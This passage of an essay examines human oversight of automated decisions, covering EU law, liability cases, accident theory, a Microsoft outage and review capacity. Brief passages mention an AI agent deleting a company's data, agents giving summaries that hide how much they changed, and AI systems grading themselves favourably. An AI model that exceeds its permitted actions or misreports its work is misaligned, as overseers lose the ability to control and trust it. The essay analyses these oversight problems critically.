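Many older systems will have longer to comply, or may never have to. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the rule that systems already on the market when the duties begin fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore keep using a hiring system from 2027 without meeting Article 26, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

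The amendment also weakened a related duty, in force since February 2025, for providers and deployers to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. According to White & Case, they now have to take measures to support that knowledge, which makes compliance easier to show even if the training doesn't work.

Even from 2028, the Act will not cover many failures of human review. It excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not have covered the targeting at Minab even if an EU country had carried out the strike. Ordinary software development is not on the list of high-risk uses, so Grafana's query and the deletion at PocketOS are left out. The list includes risk assessment and pricing for health insurance but doesn't mention claims handling, so a private insurer in Europe could argue that a system like Cigna's falls outside it.

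### When a score decides

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

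Because of the word "solely", a bank whose software rejects a loan might seem able to avoid the rule by having an employee press a button and calling the decision human. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines revised in 2018. Under these, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The guidelines don't bind courts, but Cigna's sign-off would fail this standard if the former employees are right that doctors never opened the files.

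The EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept secret which details it used and how it weighted them. It said it only supplied information, and that its customers made the decisions.

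The court treated the score itself as the decision. Otherwise, nobody would have had to explain the score to her, because SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision and the lender could say that it didn't know how the score worked. Article 22 applies to the company that produces a score if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make a contract with someone. SCHUFA's scoring is then unlawful unless one of the exceptions covers it. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so companies must obey it even if nobody complains.

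Human review at the bank does not change this if the score effectively determines the result. In Baum and Laux's terms, a bank employee who must approve each refusal is in the loop, but another company has already made the legally important decision.

The ruling leaves open how strong the reliance has to be. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the court relied on the German court's description, in which banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was low. It didn't have to decide whether a 70% refusal rate would be enough. The rate can also mislead, because an employee who reads every file and agrees with an accurate score 98% of the time can have the same rate as one who reads nothing and occasionally departs from the score by accident.

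It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when one organisation both produces the score and acts on it. The judges stressed the risk of a gap in legal protection when one company produces the score and another uses it, and that risk is smaller when the decision-maker can look up how its own score works. But the idea that a score can play a "determining role" makes just as much sense within a single company. An insurer whose staff almost always follow its software should therefore not assume that Article 22 doesn't apply just because an employee signs each decision.

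Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a package to simplify digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would shift the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its later *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, because the text appeared to drop the change. The Council announced the governments' agreed position on the package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament should have its own position in February, after which the two institutions will negotiate. The existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling still apply.

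### Paying for the machine's mistakes

When someone harmed by an organisation's AI seeks compensation, the organisation may deny responsibility for what the AI did. Air Canada tried this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death when the airline's chatbot told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his tickets. The correct policy, on another page of the same website, didn't allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

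In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot (decision quoted in Sookman, 2024). The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called it "a remarkable submission". Air Canada may not have meant to go that far. The tribunal said the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

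Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have checked the chatbot's answer against the correct page, which in effect made him its reviewer. According to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*, the tribunal thought it unreasonable to expect visitors to check one part of a website against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt a total of $812.02. The decision does not bind other courts. An airline that had tested the chatbot's answers and corrected the errors it found would have had a better defence than one that denied responsibility for the chatbot.

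California has ruled out one version of this defence by statute. AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Counsel Stack, *California § 1714.46*), bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed someone from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

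The law may be less powerful than its simplicity suggests, because it leaves other defences in place. GovBuddy's *AB 316* reproduces them, and they include evidence on causation, foreseeability and the "comparative fault of any other person or entity". If a rental firm sued PocketOS in California over its lost bookings, PocketOS could not defend itself by saying the agent had acted on its own, but it could still argue that Railway was partly at fault for deleting the data without a delay.

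Reviewers can be among those "other persons", so a defendant that AB 316 stops from blaming the AI can still blame the person who was supposed to check it. A software company could argue that a hospital's doctor should have caught its program's mistake, and the hospital could argue that the program was misleading. How fault is divided can matter a great deal, because in California a defendant generally pays only its own percentage of the damages for pain and suffering. A hospital gains little by blaming a nurse it employs, since it normally has to pay for her negligence anyway, but it may try to blame a doctor who works there as an independent contractor.

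The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume defectiveness or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

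Suppose a defective program misses a tumour on a scan, and so does the radiologist who checks the scan. Under the directive, the radiologist's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The manufacturer can later try to recover part of the money from the hospital, if national law allows it, but the patient doesn't have to wait for that dispute to be settled. The directive's preamble adds that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and it treats a machine user's lapse of concentration as foreseeable. A manufacturer will therefore find it hard to avoid liability by telling customers in the manual to check every output.

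The directive has large gaps as a remedy for failed review. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that people don't use for work, so someone who loses a loan or a job because of a wrong score can't claim under it. It also makes only manufacturers and others in the supply chain liable. A hospital that uses the software and gives its radiologists too little time is liable only under national law, where the patient usually has to prove fault. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier when AI is involved, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

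### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks rules that require human oversight can do harm of their own. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies from around the world. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments allow the use of risky algorithms on condition that people oversee them.
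2. People can't reliably do this.
3. The condition therefore removes little of the risk.
4. It nevertheless makes the algorithm look safe enough to adopt.
5. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can point to the person who should have stopped it.

He concludes that these policies legitimise flawed systems and let the institutions behind them avoid accountability, at the expense of front-line staff.

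The first premise fits Article 22 of the GDPR well, because adding a person can turn a prohibited decision into a permitted one. It fits the AI Act less well, because a provider can't use a human overseer as a substitute for meeting the Act's other requirements, which include standards for accuracy and data quality. Article 14 describes oversight as a way to deal with risks that may persist after a system has met those requirements.

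The second premise is too strong if it means that oversight never works. Reviewers in the experiments on automation bias still caught many errors, and the number depended heavily on the conditions. But the argument is almost as strong with a weaker premise, that organisations may rely on oversight without finding out whether it works. The AI Act allows this, because neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

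The fourth premise is the hardest to prove, since it depends on what agencies would have done without the rule. Some might have used the same algorithm with nobody checking it. Cigna's case offers some support for Green, although Cigna is a private company. If the reports are accurate, having doctors sign denials in bulk let it refuse small claims that it would otherwise have paid. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* describes the attitude Green worries about, saying that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is reviewing it.

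The law is less one-sided about blame than the fifth premise suggests. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's error, and the new EU directive makes manufacturers pay in full even if a reviewer was also careless. Criminal law offers more support for Green, since only Vasquez faced charges after the Tempe crash. An employer can also dismiss a reviewer without a court deciding who was at fault, so a reviewer may lose their job over an error for which the organisation is legally liable.

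The best reply to Green is that a named human gives affected people someone to appeal to. People who have lost a benefit often have information that the system lacks, such as that it has confused them with a neighbour or that a form is out of date. They need someone who can understand the mistake and reverse the decision. If a government abolished oversight because reviewers miss too many errors, it could also remove the person who hears these appeals.

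Appeals also use a reviewer's time better. A reviewer who has 480 minutes a day to check 1,000 automated decisions can spend less than half a minute on each. If the reviewer checks only the 5% that people appeal, each of those 50 cases can get more than nine minutes, and the reviewer starts with a specific reason to think the decision might be wrong. Nick van Terheyden's claim against Cigna succeeded through an appeal, though not until seven months after his blood test.

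But appeals help only people who make them, and those who are ill, busy or unaware that software was involved may never do so. An appeal after seven months comes too late for someone who needed the money for rent. The people affected at Minab had no chance to appeal.

The reply is a good defence of the right to human intervention in Article 22. It does much less to justify routine sign-off, because a government can let people appeal to a person without having an employee approve every decision beforehand. Green's own proposal would require an agency to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and to provide evidence that human oversight of it works. The public would then have a say before adoption. Giving a reviewer two minutes per case would be much harder to defend under that rule than under Article 26, because the agency would need evidence that two minutes is enough.

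## How complexity returns to a system that seems safe

An accident-free record is the easiest evidence for such an agency to offer, but it may only mean that nothing has yet triggered a latent defect, a fault that does no harm until particular conditions coincide. Two minutes may therefore be too short for a review even if 5,000 two-minute reviews have led to no known harm. People who trust a good record also tend to change the process that produced it.

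### Complexity and tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts can interact in ways nobody fully foresees. They are also tightly coupled, meaning trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in.

A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry, Perrow uses a dam as an example of a tightly coupled system that is easy to understand. When one part breaks, others may quickly follow, but the reason is plain. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can fill in for an absent teacher or put off a bad decision. Chemical plants are both complex and tightly coupled. A plant may use waste heat from one step to warm another,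 so a fault can show up in equipment that seems unrelated.

Perrow's theory concerns accidents in which two or more small failures combine. In *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, Collins quotes a passage in which two failures together start a fire and silence the fire alarm. Four things went wrong at Three Mile Island, the nuclear accident that prompted the theory. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four on its own. Perrow calls such accidents "normal", though they are rare, because they follow from the nature of the system.

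Safeguards can add to the danger, because every alarm and backup is another part that can interact with the rest of the system. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

An organisation that uses AI can become complex and tightly coupled without anyone deciding that it should. If AI agents double the number of programs, the number of pairs that can interact roughly quadruples. Ten programs form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. Waiting for review provides some slack, because a change that waits a day for approval can't break anything that day, and somebody may notice in the meantime that it conflicts with another change. Removing the wait saves time but tightens the coupling.

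### The high-reliability view

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that ran dangerous operations with very few accidents, including US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. This work, which became known as high-reliability research, attributes the low accident rates to training, learning from experience and attention to safety at every level. On a carrier, for example, even a junior sailor on deck can stop a landing.

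This research also offers an answer to a dilemma that Perrow thought might have no solution. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system, but a complex system needs local control, because the people closest to a strange fault are the most likely to understand it. La Porte and Consolini (1991) found that carrier crews switch between central and local control. They follow rank in quiet periods, but when the deck gets busy, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions.

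The political scientist Scott Sagan (1993) compared the two theories using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow, who has an interest in the result, Sagan found the high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was ineffective, and people often failed to learn from accidents because their organisations put other interests ahead of safety.

Both theories are hard to test. A believer in normal accidents can count every disaster as confirmation and put a decade without one down to luck. High-reliability researchers chose organisations that already had few accidents, so they can't say how many others had the same habits but still had an accident. Perrow makes a similar complaint about accident investigators. If they find conditions A and B after an explosion, they blame A and B without checking how many plants have both and never explode.

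The theories are more compatible than they appear in the debate, since good habits can make accidents much rarer without ruling them out. They differ more on what to do about the remaining accidents. Perrow would abandon or completely redesign systems whose accidents could kill hundreds of people, even if their staff are excellent.

### The Microsoft 365 outage

On 12 November 2026, customers around the world lost access to Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook for email and Teams for chat and video calls. The worst of the outage lasted from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a consultancy's summary of Microsoft's final report.

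Microsoft said on 13 November that the problem was "not related to cyber or AI / agents" (Windows Central, *"We are deeply sorry" Microsoft apologizes for major outage*, 2026). It said this before publishing either of its two incident reports, but the failure they describe didn't need AI and would have unfolded the same way whoever wrote the code.

The Microsoft 365 outage began with a July update to Microsoft's gateway servers, which receive users' traffic and pass it on to services such as email. The update fixed an earlier problem but introduced a new one in how Windows used locks. A lock stops two tasks from changing the same data at once by making one of them wait. Under heavy traffic, so many tasks waited for the same lock that servers ran out of memory and stopped responding. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that the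 fault was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. These can run more tasks at once, which lengthens the queue for the lock, much as faster coding lengthens the queue for a reviewer.

Microsoft tested the update under load and then installed it gradually over several weeks. It ran worldwide for more than three months "without impact", according to the preliminary report quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). The load tests had used older, weaker machines. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) says Microsoft usually tests this way to see whether an update will overwhelm the weakest part of its network. That is sensible for most faults, but this one did more damage on strong machines. The load tests missed it because they didn't use those machines, and the gradual installation missed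 it because traffic was too light to expose it.

Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that set off the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of servers, Teams traffic had moved to the gateways that handle email, and North American traffic was at its peak. The report says the network can normally handle all three at once. The preliminary report had attributed the reduction in capacity, nearly 14% of the servers, to an unrelated issue from the day before. ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026) quotes Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna as saying this reduction "had no impact on its own".

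A simplified example shows how ordinary conditions can combine like this. Suppose 100 servers each carry 100 units of traffic at the daily peak, and the defect makes any server seize up above 130 units. Teams increases traffic by 10%, maintenance removes 14 servers, and off-peak traffic is 30% lower. All these numbers are invented except the 14 servers.

| Situation | Traffic per working server |
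|---|---|
| Normal peak | 100 |
| Peak, with 14 servers out | 116 |
| Peak, with Teams traffic added | 110 |
| Outside the peak, with both | 90 |
| Peak, with both | 128 |
| Peak, with both, after two more servers fail | 131 |

The system has plenty of spare capacity under any two of the conditions. Under all three, it still works, but only until two servers fail. The network then sends those servers' traffic to the other 84, which pushes all of them over the limit. If the network had not rerouted that traffic, about 2% of users would have lost service. Without the defect, each server might have handled 200 units, and another 30 could have failed without trouble.

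The real defect had no sharp limit. It made servers more likely to stop responding as traffic rose, but the failure spread in the same way. Each time a server stopped responding, the network automatically moved its traffic to healthy servers, which then became more likely to fail. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Microsoft had divided its infrastructure into regional units with gaps between them, but a separate problem kept the gaps from containing the failure.

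Automatic redistribution is usually a good idea. On an ordinary day, losing one server in a hundred adds only 1% to the load on each of the others, and no customer notices. Microsoft also had two independent gateway systems, built differently, presumably so that a fault in one would not bring down the other. Moving Teams from one to the other kept it running for a while, but also let problems in one system add to the load on the other. This fits Perrow's warning about safeguards. Perrow credits Sagan with the stronger claim that backups can do more harm than good.

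High-reliability researchers would probably focus on the 15 hours before the outage. Scattered servers began failing in some regions soon after the Teams traffic moved, but Microsoft did not realise it had a larger problem. An organisation that investigates small failures might have found the cause while the network was still running. However, a network of this size probably has a few failing servers on most days, so the warning was harder to recognise at the time than it is in hindsight.

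Engineers usually fix a bad update by undoing it, and the on-call engineers at Grafana began that way. At Microsoft, undoing recent updates had no effect because the defect was more than three months old. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour of Windows, and whenever they brought servers back, waiting traffic overwhelmed them again. Quick reversal, which teams often cite to justify lighter review, works for mistakes that show up quickly, but a latent defect may surface only after other changes depend on the faulty one.

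### What an interface leaves out

After the first serious alert, Microsoft's engineers took about three hours to work out why the load on their servers was so high. Many servers had stopped responding, so the rest had more to do, even though overall traffic had not increased. A busy server can look the same on a screen whether the cause is failed servers or too many users. Spreading traffic more widely helps if there are too many users, but can make matters worse if the traffic itself is knocking out servers.

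Every useful interface leaves out details, because nobody could work with all of them at once. *Kill Chain* reports that a Pentagon official called Maven an "abstraction layer", a programmer's term for software that hides the complexity underneath. Hiding details causes problems when one of them turns out to matter, as the extra permissions on PocketOS's token did.

AI agents make it easier to hide complexity, because they can summarise their own work. An agent may report that it has fixed a billing error and that all the tests pass. That report could describe a change to one line or to twenty files in three services. As agents take on larger jobs, what the reviewer sees can stay much the same while the number of things that could go wrong grows.

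### Checks that share a source

A second check is much less effective at catching what the first one missed if both rely on the same information.

During NATO's 1999 air war against Yugoslavia, its commander, General Wesley Clark, demanded 2,000 targets. The CIA proposed one, the headquarters of a Yugoslav government agency that handled military supplies. *Kill Chain* recounts what followed, drawing on a book by Jon Lindsay, a US Navy intelligence officer during the war. Analysts had the agency's street address but not its coordinates, so they estimated its position from three outdated maps. The building they chose was the Chinese embassy, 440 metres from the right one. The State Department knew the embassy had moved there a few years earlier, but the military's database of buildings still had the old location.

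Several reviews approved the target, each relying on the one before. Lindsay calls this circular reporting, and says the growing number of documents "created the illusion of multiple validations". On the night of the attack, an intelligence analyst phoned headquarters with doubts. When asked specifically about the danger to civilians, he couldn't put a concern into words, so the strike went ahead and killed three Chinese journalists.

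A short formula shows how much a shared source matters. Suppose two checks each miss a share *m* of errors. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both checks always miss the same errors. The share of errors that gets past both is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

The m² term is the share of errors that both checks would miss if their misses were unrelated. The rest is the extra share they both miss because of what they have in common. If each check misses 20% of errors and the misses are unrelated, 4% get past both, so the second check catches four fifths of what the first missed. If ρ is 0.5, 12% get past both, and the second check catches only two fifths of what the first missed. If ρ is 1, it catches none of them. The embassy reviews were probably close to the last case, at least for errors in the location.

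A less accurate second check can therefore catch more of the errors that the first one misses. If the second check misses 40% of errors but its misses are unrelated to those of the first, only 8% of errors get past both, compared with 12% when the second check is more accurate but its misses are correlated with those of the first. In Belgrade, a diplomat who knew nothing about targeting but had visited the new embassy would have been more useful than another targeting expert with the same maps.

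Even reviewers who never speak to each other are rarely independent, because some errors are harder to catch than others. If every reviewer catches all the easy errors and misses 40% of the hard ones, and half of all errors are hard, each misses 20% overall. Two of them together miss 8%, twice the 4% they would miss if all errors were equally hard to catch. Reviewers may also be less careful when they know somebody else will check. If two reviewers each miss 35% of errors because they count on the other, about 12% get past both, even if their misses are unrelated.

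AI makes it easy to add checks that tend to miss the same errors. A company can have one model write code, a second copy write the tests and a third review the change, but all three may misunderstand the request in the same way. Monperrus acknowledges this problem, and using models from different developers should help somewhat. A human reviewer who reads the AI's summary before the code may not be very independent either, because if the summary leaves out a problem, the reviewer has less reason to look for it.

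### Drift after success

Success can weaken a process by encouraging people to relax it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how this happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to reach them. When engineers found damaged rings after an early flight, they studied the problem and judged the risk acceptable. Later flights also came back with damaged rings, and each safe return made the damage seem more normal. Nobody had to break a rule, because the engineers kept revising what counted as acceptable. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

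The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a more general explanation in 1997. Managers push for lower costs, and workers look for ways to make their jobs manageable. Both pressures move a process towards the point where it becomes unsafe, but nobody can see exactly where that point is. Review is under both pressures when managers want more output and reviewers want to get through the queue. Shorter reviews serve both aims, and nobody sees the harm until something fails.

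A process can lose most of its protection this way without an accident happening. Suppose a company faces ten dangerous errors a year and has five independent safeguards, each of which stops 80% of the errors that reach it.

| Safeguards left | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 312 years |
| 4 | 62 years |
| 3 | 12.5 years |
| 2 | 2.5 years |

If the company drops one safeguard at the start of each year, it will have two left after three years. It still has about a 60% chance of getting through those three years without an accident. Its managers could present each cut as a success and use it to justify the next, even though the risk has become 125 times as high.

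People who use AI agents seem to loosen their control with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 completed sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

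Anthropic reads this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed, or in Baum and Laux's terms, from being in the loop to being on it. That can be sensible for people who have learned which tasks the agent does well and were probably approving most requests without reading them anyway. The data can't show whether they still interrupt when it matters. People who trusted the agent from the start may also be more likely to keep using it, which would make experience look more important than it is.

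Organisations can drift in the same way. For example, the company that He and colleagues studied merged more changes without human review while reverts stayed flat. Organisations can also face pressure to cut checks for reasons unrelated to safety. Perrow describes a large reinsurance company that found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring property well. It hired more traders and cut the number of property inspectors, which left the remaining inspectors too little time to assess risks properly. Losses from fires and explosions rose, but the currency profits more than covered them, so the company had no financial reason to restore the inspections.

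### Fading skill

Bainbridge's warning about lost practice may apply to doctors too. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI into colonoscopies to highlight possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

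The drop is large for such a short period, and loss of skill may not explain all of it. The study was observational, so the patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The centres were also busier, going from 795 colonoscopies in the period before to 1,382 in the period after, counting those with AI, so doctors may have rushed or been more tired. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 percentage points.

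If doctors do lose skill this way, their hospital may not notice until the AI goes down or meets a kind of growth it can't recognise. The hospital would still list two checks on each examination, the AI's and the doctor's, but the doctor's would be weaker. Doctors who get used to looking where the AI points may also start missing what the AI misses, which would raise ρ as well as *m*.

### What a clean record proves

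Suppose an AI system has handled 300 cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. For *n* cases without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n.

This is reassuring if failures do little harm. But for a system that handles 10,000 cases a day, a failure rate of 1% would mean 100 failures a day, and 300 clean cases can't rule that out. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 clean cases.

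Before Challenger's last flight, NASA had completed 24 shuttle flights without losing a crew. That record alone put an upper bound of about 12% on the chance of losing a crew on any one flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100, while managers put it at one in 100,000. Supporting the managers' figure from the record alone would have taken about 300,000 safe flights. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

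The bound also applies only while conditions stay the same. According to the commission, the air temperature at Challenger's launch was 15°F (about 8°C) lower than at any of the 24 earlier launches, and cold made the rubber rings slower to seal. Microsoft's gateway servers had run the July update for more than three months, but the record contained little or no evidence about how they would behave under all three conditions at once. For an AI system, a new model, a new type of customer or a doubling of reviewers' workload can also make past results less informative. The old cases still provide some evidence, but nobody can say how much without knowing whether the change matters.

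A safety record may also look clean because of what people count. Perrow notes that American petrochemical companies gave some of their most dangerous work to outside contractors, whose deaths did not appear in the industry's safety statistics. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because other conditions were missing, such as wind blowing towards a crowded neighbourhood, so a list of disasters would have left them all out.

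A system can also produce the data used to judge its own performance. In the Vietnam War, the US Air Force scattered 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail to detect supply trucks and direct air strikes. *Kill Chain* describes how North Vietnamese soldiers deliberately triggered the sensors with herds of animals and recordings of engines. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks. Its claims for one year exceeded the number of trucks the CIA believed existed in all of North Vietnam. An AI system that grades its own decisions could similarly overstate its performance.

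Perhaps the most tempting mistake is to treat the good record of a process with human review as evidence that the review is unnecessary. Suppose an AI system makes errors in 5% of cases and a reviewer catches 95% of them. One case in 400 ends in failure, so the chance of 300 clean cases in a row is about 47%. A manager who sees that record might remove the reviewer, and the company should then expect about 15 failures in the next 300 cases.

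## Keeping review within human capacity

A manager who keeps a human reviewer still has to give that person time to review. If AI produces more than people can check, an organisation can accept less work, change how reviewers use their time, have authors and machines do some of the checking, or slow down. It can also decide, before anything fails, who may stop the process.

### Letting less in

Naito's case for limiting the flow starts from the condition V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L the reviewer time each one needs, and C the reviewer time available. Naito assumes that AI makes the load, V × L, grow by a steady percentage each year, while hiring and training add capacity in roughly equal steps. The load must then exceed capacity sooner or later. In the simplest case, capacity starts at *s* times the load and stays fixed, the load grows at a rate *g* per year, and capacity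 runs out after

t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g)

years. If the load grows by 30% a year and reviewers start with twice the time they need, they run out in 2.6 years. Doubling the staff buys another 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% stretches the original 2.6 years to five, and stopping the growth solves the problem for good.

Naito proposes a fixed limit on reviewers' hours, such as 100 a week for a whole office, and a mandatory wait for people whose submissions would take up unusually many of those hours. A computer would estimate the demand by counting, because judging the content would use up the time the scheme is meant to save. For instance, a patent application with twice the median number of claims, pages and references would score 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Submitters who score above a threshold would have to wait at an office that checks their identity. If the base wait were two hours, a score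 of 8 would mean waiting 16 hours. A rich company could pay people to wait, but adding more people would cost it more than copying documents.

Naito uses the waiting room to prove that such a charge is possible, but doesn't recommend it because it would be hard on disabled people and anyone who lives far away. In simulations with assumed growth rates, the scheme delayed the overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. If submitters learned to get around the score within about six years, the scheme usually gained no time. When the European Patent Office raised its fees for extra claims in 2008, patent applicants adapted by writing fewer claims while keeping the same breadth of protection.

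This argument applies to institutions that take submissions from anyone, such as patent offices, courts and journals. Naito excludes hospitals that control their own caseload. Cigna and the Pentagon also chose how many claims and targets to process, so they could have stayed within their review capacity by processing fewer.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried a simpler limit of five papers per author. It received about 800 papers in each of the last two years. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers write that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. They guessed that they would receive 1,200 to 1,600 papers for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list of submissions has 1,665.

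Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap, so the total doesn't show that the cap failed. At least one researcher reached the limit, with five papers in a row on the list. But a cap per author restricts only the most prolific people, and 800 newcomers with one paper each could double the total without any of them nearing the limit. The programme committee has 99 members. If every paper gets three reviews, each member must write about 50 in the 13 weeks between the deadline and the decisions, unless members pass some to outside reviewers.

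ICLR, the machine-learning conference, allows 20 papers per author, but only one from an author who has never published at a major conference in the area. Its submissions still tripled in a year, from 20,000 to 60,000, by STOC's count. The limit on newcomers is better suited to a sudden influx than the 20-paper cap, but it prevents a new student with two good papers from submitting both.

*Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects in the AI era* (Chiang, 2026) describes how open-source projects, whose reviewers are often volunteers, have restricted what outsiders can send them. One project, curl, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data over networks, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026. According to Chiang, more than 15% of the reports described real flaws in the payment programme's first years, but fewer than 5% have since 2025,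 so developers have had to read more than three times as many reports to find each real flaw. Curl's founder blames AI-written reports. But the payments had also brought in reports of 87 confirmed flaws since 2019, and some people may not look for more without being paid.

GitHub now lets projects close pull requests to outsiders or limit how many each outsider can have open at once. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that the drawing tool tldraw refuses outside pull requests altogether. *The Final Bottleneck* describes a project called Pi that automatically closes pull requests from people who aren't already trusted. The essay presents slowing the inflow as one option and leaves open whether people should adapt to the faster pace instead. Outright bans on AI-generated work are less common. Chiang counts 24 bans among the 221 large projects on a tracking site, and most of the others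 accept AI-assisted work on conditions such as disclosure.

Chiang worries that projects will mistake these limits for security. Attackers have put malicious code into widely used software through accounts the projects already trusted, which a rule against strangers would not prevent. Such a rule also keeps out people who might have become reviewers.

A company can limit its own staff more gently by capping the number of unreviewed changes each developer may have open. Developers who reach the cap can then help clear the queue by reviewing someone else's work.

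### More time for the risky items

A reviewer can also catch more errors in the same number of hours by spending more time on the items most likely to contain them. The reviewer in the earlier model had 480 minutes for 60 items and about a 10% chance of spotting an error in each minute of reading. Suppose 12 of the items each have a 20% chance of containing an error, and the other 48 each have a 1.25% chance. The average number of errors is still three, but 2.4 of them are in the 12 riskier items. If the reviewer spends eight minutes on every item, about 1.35 errors are missed on average. Spending 30 minutes on each riskier item and 2.5 on each of the others reduces that to about 0.59, and no other split of the time reduces it noticeably further.

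This only works if the reviewer knows which items are risky. The table shows what happens when the reviewer still picks 12 items for a long read but picks some wrongly. The last column uses a milder split of 20 and 5 minutes.

| Risky items picked for a long read | Errors escaping, 30 and 2.5 minutes | Errors escaping, 20 and 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 9 of 12 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
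| 6 of 12 | 1.41 | 1.22 |
| Picked at random | 1.90 | 1.54 |

When half the risky items are in the wrong pile, the sharp split is worse than giving every item eight minutes, but the milder split is still better. When the sorting is perfect, the milder split is only slightly worse than the sharp one. An organisation that doesn't know how good its sorting is should probably start with the milder split.

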